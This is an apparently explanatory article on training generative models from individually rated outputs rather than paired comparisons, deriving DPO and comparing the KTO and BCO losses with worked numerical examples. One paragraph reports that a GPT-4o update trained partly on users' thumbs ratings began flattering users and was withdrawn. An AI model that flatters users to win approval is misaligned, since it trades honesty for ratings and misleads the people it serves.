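# Training generative models on individually rated samples instead of paired comparisons

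## What does it mean to learn from samples rated one at a time?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other material by sampling, which means drawing an output at random from a probability distribution over everything it could produce. The distribution usually depends on a prompt, such as a question or a description of a picture. Training on a large body of existing material makes the outputs plausible, but it doesn't make them what people want. Developers therefore add a later stage, called preference training, which uses judgements of the model's outputs to adjust its probabilities.

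Suppose someone asks an image generator for a red bicycle against a wall, gets one with three wheels and clicks thumbs down. The click judges that picture on its own. If a paid annotator instead picks the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, the choice doesn't show whether either is good, since both bicycles may have three wheels. Most of the theory of preference training was developed for comparisons. Clicks are more plentiful but harder to turn into a training loss, because the algebra includes a term that is constant for each prompt but differs between prompts, and it cancels only when two outputs share a prompt.

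### Pairs, likes and scores

Here, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model produces $y$ given $x$. A paired comparison is a record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the output that won and the output that lost. An individually rated sample is a record $(x, y, r)$, where $r$ is the rating of that output. Richemond, Tang and colleagues call such records single-trajectory data in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024). The rating may be binary, with 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, or scalar, such as a mark out of ten.

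Binary ratings split the data into a liked set $D^+$ and a disliked set $D^-$, with underlying distributions $p^+$ and $p^-$. Here $p^+(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ among the liked answers to $x$. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) treats paired comparisons and binary ratings as alternative inputs to the same task, using either triples from one dataset or single outputs from $D^+$ and $D^-$. The two sets can differ in size, and a prompt in one need not appear in the other. Both formats also apply beyond text. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that make an image by removing noise step by step, lists pairwise and binary feedback, as well as listwise feedback, in which a person ranks several outputs at once.

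Converting a pair into single ratings is easy but loses information. In most of their experiments in *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled every winner as liked and every loser as disliked, an assumption they call naive. If both pictures in a pair show a bicycle with three wheels, the better one still counts as liked. For scored outputs, they suggest treating those above a threshold as liked and those below it as disliked, and giving more weight to extreme scores.

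Individual ratings often can't be converted into pairs. A pair needs a liked and a disliked output for the same prompt, but a user who asks a question once and rates the answer supplies only one of them. Sampling more outputs may not supply the other. If a model succeeds on a prompt 95% of the time, four independent outputs will all be good in 81% of cases ($0.95^4$), leaving no bad output to pair with a good one. Similarly, a prompt that the model nearly always fails rarely yields a good output. Developers run into this problem in speech generation, for example. A method that requires pairs discards these prompts, even though each rating on them is usable evidence about its output.

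### What products collect

Richemond and colleagues point out that user logs contain mostly individually rated samples. Comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas users can give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at a much larger scale. They add that comparison gets harder as models improve, because an annotator must then choose between two strong answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses individual ratings from Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to leave a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team built a set of a million rated examples from this traffic, oversampling to raise the share of hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart. A zero in this data means only that the user left no heart, which is a much weaker signal than a dislike. The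 project still relied on comparisons by expert annotators for helpfulness and safety.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal computed from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users, and thought the new signal had probably contributed. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side preferences when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, but these tests require the company to generate a second answer and the user to read it.

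Both companies used the ratings to form a reward and then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new outputs, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the better ones. The losses covered here train the generative model directly on the rated samples, without this loop. Most of their mathematics comes from the pairwise case.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard account of a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

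$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of winning the comparison if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. To estimate the hidden reward, developers train a second network, the reward model, to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the recorded comparisons. This is ordinary classification, with the winner's identity as the label.

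*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives another reading of the same formula. It starts from the Luce choice rule of mathematical psychology, in which a person holds an implicit distribution $p^*$ over outcomes and picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p^*(y_1)/(p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2))$. If annotators behave that way, the best-fitting reward equals $\log p^*$ plus a constant that the data cannot determine.

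That undetermined constant matters for single ratings because likes, unlike comparisons, carry information about the level of the reward on a prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every output for one prompt changes no predicted comparison. But if the chance of a like is $\sigma(r(x,y))$, the obvious analogue for a single rating, the same shift raises an output's chance of a like from 50% to more than 99%.

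### The model that the reward implies

Given a reward, one could train the model to maximise it and nothing else. The result tends to be bad, because the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and because the generative model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

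$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means optimizing this objective with reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

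The objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Fix one prompt, and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a tilted version of the reference model, in which each output's probability grows or shrinks with its reward:

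$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the expression into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the expression is smallest when the KL term is zero, which happens at $\pi = \pi^*$.

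A small $\beta$ shifts the reference model strongly towards high rewards, and a large one leaves it almost unchanged. The normaliser $Z(x)$ also determines the optimal value of the original objective, which is $\beta \log Z(x)$ on prompt $x$. This is the best the model can do on that prompt after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This value is high for prompts that the reference model already answers well.

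### DPO in a few lines

Rafailov and colleagues then run the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the log-ratio reward. It is positive for an output that training has made more probable and negative for one that it has made less probable. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a winner and a loser on the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It disappears. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, DPO:

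$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta d_w - \beta d_l)\big], \qquad d_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $d_w$ is the winner's log-ratio, $d_l$ is the loser's, and the average runs over the recorded comparisons.

The loss can be computed from four probabilities, two from each model. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Each gradient step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with most weight on pairs in which the loser still has the higher log-ratio reward.

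The cancellation does not depend on the outputs being text. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses it for generated material structures, where two candidates share a condition instead of a prompt, so the normaliser still cancels.

### The term that does not cancel

Ethayarajh and colleagues state that, for the optimal model, the log-ratio reward of an output equals its true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that varies with the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt cancels this term, but with a single rated output it remains. A like is evidence about the true reward, while the model's probabilities give only the log-ratio reward.

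For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, good outputs have reward 2, and bad outputs have reward 0. The reference model gives a good output 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. Then $Z$ is $0.9e^2 + 0.1 \approx 6.75$ for the easy prompt and $0.1e^2 + 0.9 \approx 1.64$ for the hard one.

| Prompt | Output | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio reward |
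|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | good | 2 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.09 |
| Easy | bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.015 | −1.91 |
| Hard | good | 2 | 0.10 | 0.451 | 1.51 |
| Hard | bad | 0 | 0.90 | 0.549 | −0.49 |

The two good outputs are equally good, and the model is optimal on both prompts, yet one has a log-ratio reward of 0.09 and the other 1.51. This doesn't affect DPO, which uses only the gap between good and bad within each prompt, and that gap is exactly 2 for both. On the easy prompt, the good output starts with a probability of 0.90, so even if that rises to 1, its log-ratio reward can't exceed $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. A loss that pushed every liked output towards a log-ratio reward of, say, 1 would keep pushing this one up without ever reaching the target.

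Even the sign of the log-ratio reward can mislead. If the reference model responds to a third prompt with a bad output of reward 0 half the time and a terrible one of reward −2 the other half, $\log Z$ is about −0.57. In the optimal model, the bad output then has a log-ratio reward of +0.57 because the alternative is worse. This is well above the 0.09 of the good output on the easy prompt.

A shift in reward that depends only on the prompt matters when samples are rated one at a time. The reward must be inferred from verdicts that depend on its absolute level, so a loss that compares every output on every prompt with the same fixed level will infer the wrong reward from some of them. DPO may ignore the shift because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal model. However, their proof applies to a reward that has already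 been specified for every output.

Computing $Z(x)$ exactly is infeasible because, for answers of 100 tokens (the word-pieces from which language models build text) and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms. Estimating it from samples requires the rewards of outputs that nobody has rated, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the estimate as computationally demanding even with a learned reward. Richemond and colleagues conclude that with single ratings the term has to be learned explicitly, and they train a second network for it. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) instead measures each output against a reference point shared by a whole batch of examples, which Richemond and colleagues interpret as assuming that $Z$ is the same for every prompt in the batch. BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) treats the log-ratio reward as the logit of a like/dislike classifier, the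 number that $\sigma$ turns into a probability, so it faces the same problem of setting the reward's absolute level.

### What the cancellation costs

Using pairs removes the normaliser $Z(x)$ from the DPO loss, but Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that nothing in the loss then keeps the overall level of the probabilities in place. In their example, a reference model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label ranks B above A. Training might lead to a model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, or to one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. B is twice as probable as A in both, so the DPO loss is identical. In the second model, however, the preferred output B has lost a third of its original probability, and the probability of C, which nobody judged, has more than doubled.

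Researchers have observed this pattern, in which winner and loser both become less probable, and call it likelihood displacement. Im and colleagues attribute it to the missing normaliser, while other work they cite attributes it to close similarity between the two responses. To support their explanation, they added a penalty that keeps the pair's combined length-normalised probability near its reference value. The winners' probabilities then stayed roughly level under DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. This result makes their explanation plausible, but such a penalty would probably reduce displacement whatever its cause.

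With single ratings, a loss that includes a separate term for the liked output B takes different values for the two models in the example, because B's log-ratio reward is positive in one and negative in the other. The level of the reward is a nuisance to estimate, but it is also information that DPO discards.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

The KL divergence has already appeared in two roles, as the penalty for drift and as the quantity $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$ that the optimal model brings to zero. It belongs to a larger family. For a target distribution $P$ and a model $Q$, an f-divergence is

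$$D_f(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is any convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The argument $u = P(y)/Q(y)$ is a density ratio: how many times more probable an output is under one distribution than under the other. The function $f$ fixes how much each departure from a ratio of 1 adds to the total. The formula assumes that $Q$ gives every output some probability; where it does not, the sum needs a limiting value.

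The last column below shows each divergence when the target gives two outputs probabilities of 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

| Divergence | Formula | $f(u)$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum P\log(P/Q)$ | $u\log u$ | 1.61 |
| Reverse KL | $\sum Q\log(Q/P)$ | $-\log u$ | 0.64 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert P-Q\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | 0.49 |
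| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert M)$, with $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$ | $\tfrac12\big[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$ | 0.19 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs, and it never exceeds 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. Neither KL divergence has an upper limit.

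The direction of KL matters in practice. If the model in the example gives the second output zero probability, the forward KL becomes infinite, because the target still produces an output that the model cannot. The reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Minimising forward KL therefore forces a model to cover everything in the target, at the risk of spreading probability over poor outputs in between. With reverse KL, a model of limited capacity can concentrate on one region of the target and miss the rest.

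RLHF with a KL penalty is a reverse-KL method because its objective differs from $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$ only by a constant. Dumoulin and colleagues credit this result to Korbak and others. DPO has the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons cover the possible outputs, but it trains by classifying pairs, and with limited data the two methods can produce different models. Minimising the forward KL requires samples from the target, and the liked outputs are samples from $p^+$. Ordinary supervised training on them, with no reward and no reference model, therefore minimises the forward KL from $p^+$ to the model, though it makes no use of the dislikes.

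## How does a like or a dislike become a training loss?

The simplest loss that uses both likes and dislikes raises the log-probability of every liked output and lowers that of every disliked one, with constant weight. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering it for disliked outputs long after the model has stopped producing them. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a loss of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 46.3% to 6.1%.

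In both KTO and BCO, a sample affects training less once the model has learned it. The two methods differ in how they handle samples the model gets badly wrong and in how they set the reward level that separates likes from dislikes.

### The value function behind KTO

KTO takes its shape from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman asked people what certain sum they would accept in place of various gambles, and proposed this function for the subjective value of an outcome $z$:

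$$v(z) = \begin{cases} g^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (g \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (g < 0), \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } g = z - z_0.$$

The median person had $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, gaining \$100 has a value of 57.5 and gaining \$200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much. Losing \$100 has a value of −129.5, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

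Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the money with the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. They concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles, so the justification for KTO is how well it trains models, not the psychology.

They also had to change the function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The slope of $g^{0.88}$ is infinite at the reference point, and every sample starts exactly there, since the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ has a similar shape, flattening out for large gains and large losses, but its slope is finite everywhere. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the value of a sample becomes

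$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is liked} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is disliked,} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a liked sample and $\lambda_U$ for a disliked one. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going negative. With both weights at 1, a liked output costs 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 once its reward is 2 above the reference point.

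The two weights replace the loss-aversion number $\lambda$, and the final loss contains neither 0.88 nor 2.25. In practice, the weights mostly correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on liked samples be between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on disliked ones. With one like for every ten dislikes, each like would get 10 to 15 times the weight of each dislike. This range favours gains over losses, the opposite of loss aversion. They say this is because most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones, and they suggest weighting dislikes more heavily for tasks such as reducing toxic output.

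Researchers still use this form. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to models that write code and keeps the logistic value, the two weights and KTO's definition of the reference point.

### A reference point that moves with the model

For $z_0$, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an output against everything else the model might have produced. The reference point is then the average log-ratio of the trained model's own outputs, which is a KL divergence by definition:

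$$z_0 = \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference point is the KL divergence between the model and its starting version, so it is zero at first and grows as the model drifts. Suppose training makes liked answers more probable through a crude change, such as making every answer more enthusiastic. This also raises the KL divergence, so the rewards of the liked answers rise little relative to the reference point. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers from the others.

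Computing this average would require sampling new outputs throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the rated outputs in each small batch. It shifts them by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second prompt's answer, the second gets the third's, and the last gets the first's. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

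If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, all four samples in the batch get a reference point of 0.1. Using the correctly matched outputs would take less computation, but people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios are unusually large.

The estimate is crude. A model asked about bicycles would rarely reply with a paragraph on French verbs, so we learn little from the log-ratio of that reply about the outputs the model does produce. The average can also be negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the estimate biased but convenient. They argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards whatever outputs they had rated recently, but this justifies only having some bias, not this particular one.

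The estimate also requires an extra pass through the model for every batch. *PIPA* (2025), which presents a competing method for liked and disliked samples, lists this among KTO's drawbacks. Small batches produce poor estimates, so Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, recommends at least four samples per step on each device. Accumulating many smaller batches into one update doesn't help, because the estimate is still made separately for each batch.

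KTO treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this to stabilise training, and say that the term exists only to control where the loss flattens out. The loss for disliked samples falls as $z_0$ rises, which suggests that if gradients flowed through the reference point, the model could reduce this loss by drifting away from the reference model in any direction. With $\hat z_0$ held constant, the reference point affects the size of a sample's gradient but not its direction. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, it therefore doesn't directly pull the model back towards the reference model.

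### Does KTO need the reference point?

When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They still consider zero acceptable when the model has first had supervised training on the same liked outputs, because the estimate of $z_0$ then quickly approaches zero anyway.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this simplification more widely. Their APO-zero-unpaired loss fixes the KL term at zero, leaving $-\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ for a liked sample and $+\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ for a disliked one, up to a constant. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, on four datasets of paired answers, treating each answer as a separate sample. They scored the trained models on MixEval-Hard, a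 benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

Neither KTO nor APO-zero-unpaired was clearly better. KTO scored higher on answers taken from other models and on Llama's answers after a stronger model had lightly revised them. APO-zero-unpaired scored higher when Llama had written both answers, and when the stronger model had written the liked answer from scratch. The largest gap in average score was about 3 points, in KTO's favour, on the revised answers. KTO was consistently slower to train. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say it can take 60% longer, although the running times they list work out at 40% to 54%.

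A positive reference point changes which samples affect training most. If $\beta z_0$ is 1, KTO has its strongest effect on liked outputs whose reward is 1, whereas the effect of APO-zero-unpaired is strongest at 0 and already weaker at 1. For disliked outputs, KTO's effect starts to weaken sooner as the reward falls. Which method is better probably depends on how the liked outputs compare with what the model already produces.

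Both losses always raise the probability of a liked output, which can make the model worse. For example, a user might like an answer that deserves 8 out of 10 when the model's answers usually deserve 9. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. Hugging Face therefore recommends APO-zero-unpaired when the liked outputs are better than the model's usual ones, but the same condition applies to KTO.

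### Human-aware losses

KTO and DPO look quite different, but Ethayarajh and colleagues show that both belong to a family they call human-aware losses. A loss in this family has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)\Big] + C,$$

where the function $v_{x,y}$ never decreases and $Q$ is a distribution over outputs that supplies the reference point. The coefficients $a_{x,y}$, the functions $v_{x,y}$ and the constant $C$ may depend on the data but not on either model. In KTO, $Q$ is the trained model. In DPO, $Q$ puts all its probability on the losing output, so the loser serves as the winner's reference point.

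When the trained model and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio reward is zero, so a loss that depends on the model only through these rewards must have the same value for any model. For DPO, that value is $\log 2$. Conditional supervised training, which labels each training example as good or bad and then prompts the model for good outputs, doesn't meet this condition because its loss depends on the model's own probabilities.

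Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses with two other losses on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because the experiment tested only two losses of each kind, it can't show whether the advantage came from being human-aware or from other differences between the methods.

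One of the human-aware losses in these tests was a simplified form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It trained on existing outputs, with a reward of +1 for each winner and −1 for each loser, and did not compare the outputs within a pair. It still matched DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. This suggested that binary labels might be enough with the right loss, and led to KTO.

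### BCO, a classifier made from a generative model

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from ordinary classification instead of psychology. Suppose the chance that a user likes an output is $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a constant shift. The generative model then doubles as a like/dislike classifier, and the usual loss for training a classifier, cross-entropy, gives

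$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D^+}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \delta\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D^-}\big[\log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)\big].$$

An output whose reward is 2 above $\delta$ has a predicted 88% chance of a like. The loss is 0.13 if the user likes it and 2.13 if not. The full method also reweights the disliked samples when likes and dislikes come from different kinds of prompts.

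Jung and colleagues justify this loss by showing that it bounds the DPO loss from above. Take a liked output $y_w$ and a disliked output $y_l$ for the same prompt, and let $a = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \delta$ and $b = \delta - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The shift cancels in their sum, which is the gap in reward that DPO uses. The proof takes one line:

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}} \;<\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}} = \sigma(a+b).$$

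Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality, so $-\log\sigma(a+b) < -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b)$. The left side is the DPO loss on the pair, and the right side is the BCO loss on the same two outputs rated separately. If the BCO loss is 0.3, the DPO loss is below 0.3.

A low BCO loss guarantees a low DPO loss, but a model can have a low DPO loss and a high BCO loss. Because the BCO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, minimising it can produce a different model from minimising the DPO loss, particularly when the two losses are far apart. The argument also assumes that liked and disliked outputs come from the same prompts, which may not be true of individually rated data.

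The bound holds for every value of $\delta$, but it is tightest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. The inequality discards $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$, so the gap is smallest when this sum is smallest. Since $a + b$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, that happens when $a = b$. If the rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO loss is 1.36 with $\delta = 0$ and 0.63 with $\delta = 2$, which is still about five times the DPO loss.

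Without pairs, each prompt has no midpoint of its own, so Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of all liked samples and the average reward of all disliked ones. They use a moving average to keep $\delta$ steady during training. In one test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, adding this shift to plain cross-entropy slightly raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 12.2% to 13.8%.

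### What each loss does with surprising ratings

Both losses raise the log-probability of a liked output and lower that of a disliked one, but with different strengths. Let $u$ be the log-ratio reward minus the reference point, which is $\beta\hat z_0$ in KTO and $\delta$ in BCO. Leaving out $\beta$ and the class weights, the size of the gradient with respect to the log-probability is $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$ for every KTO sample. For BCO, it is $1 - \sigma(u)$ for a liked sample and $\sigma(u)$ for a disliked one.

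| $u$ | KTO, liked or disliked | BCO, liked | BCO, disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The losses give almost no weight to samples that the model has already learned, such as a liked output at $u = 5$. But for a liked output at $u = -5$, which the model has learned to avoid, BCO gives almost the greatest possible weight, about 150 times as much as KTO does.

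Suppose a user gives a terrible answer a thumbs up by mistake. At the start of training, $u$ is about 0, and KTO gives the mistake as much weight as any other sample. As the model learns from other ratings to avoid such answers, $u$ falls, and KTO's weight on the mistake shrinks toward zero. BCO's weight on it grows, so the mistake keeps training the model toward bad answers.

But KTO would also give little weight to a correct answer to an unusual problem if it looked like many wrong answers, because the loss can't distinguish a mislabelled sample from a hard one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore fail to learn difficult material, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. For a log-ratio 50 below $z_0$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes $u$ from $-5$ to $-0.5$ and raises the weight from 0.007 to 0.235. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary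 Feedback* (2026) describes BCO's behaviour as an advantage because the gradients remain informative across samples.

The losses also behave differently when people disagree. If 60% of the users who rate an output like it, BCO's loss is lowest where the predicted chance of a like is 60%, at $u \approx 0.41$. KTO's average loss on the same output, with equal weights, is $0.6 - 0.2\,\sigma(u)$. This keeps falling as $u$ rises, so KTO keeps raising the output's probability, though more and more gently. At 40% approval it would lower the probability instead. In effect, KTO follows the majority, which Ethayarajh and colleagues note is hard to reconcile with many theories of fairness.

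Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ in KTO gives it BCO's gradient strengths but keeps KTO's reference point. In an experiment with one model and one dataset, UltraFeedback, this change lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 11.0 points on GSM8K, but raised the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, by 5.4 points. The results suggest that giving less weight to surprising labels can help a great deal on some tasks, but the experiment didn't test BCO itself.

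### One reference point for every prompt

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) describes $z_0$ and $\delta$ as reference constants. Both have to compensate for the missing normaliser $Z(x)$, though neither estimates it directly. For the optimal model, the true reward equals $\hat r(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$. If users like an output with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - c)$ for some fixed threshold $c$, the correct shift for BCO is $c - \beta\log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, but BCO uses the same shift for every prompt.

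KTO's reference point would come closer if KTO could compute it exactly for each prompt. Averaging the true reward over the optimal model's own outputs gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting this average from the true reward of a single output removes the normaliser:

$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big] = \hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

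With an exact KL term, the loss would therefore measure how much better an output is than the model's average on that prompt. This comparison doesn't depend on $Z(x)$, though it differs from the fixed standard that the user applied. With the batch estimate, the comparison does depend on $Z(x)$, because the estimate is the same for every prompt in the batch.

The easy and hard prompts from the earlier example, where good outputs have reward 2 and bad ones 0, show the size of the errors. Suppose the model is already optimal on both prompts and all four outputs receive equally many ratings. Suppose also that $c = 1$, so users like 73% of good outputs and 27% of bad ones. BCO's rule then gives $\delta = -0.20$. The exact KL is 0.06 on the easy prompt and 0.41 on the hard one, and the last column uses their average, 0.23, as an idealised shared value.

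| Prompt | Output | $r - c$ | BCO, shared $\delta$ | KTO, exact KL | KTO, shared KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | good | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Easy | bad | −1.00 | −1.71 | −1.97 | −2.14 |
| Hard | good | 1.00 | 1.71 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
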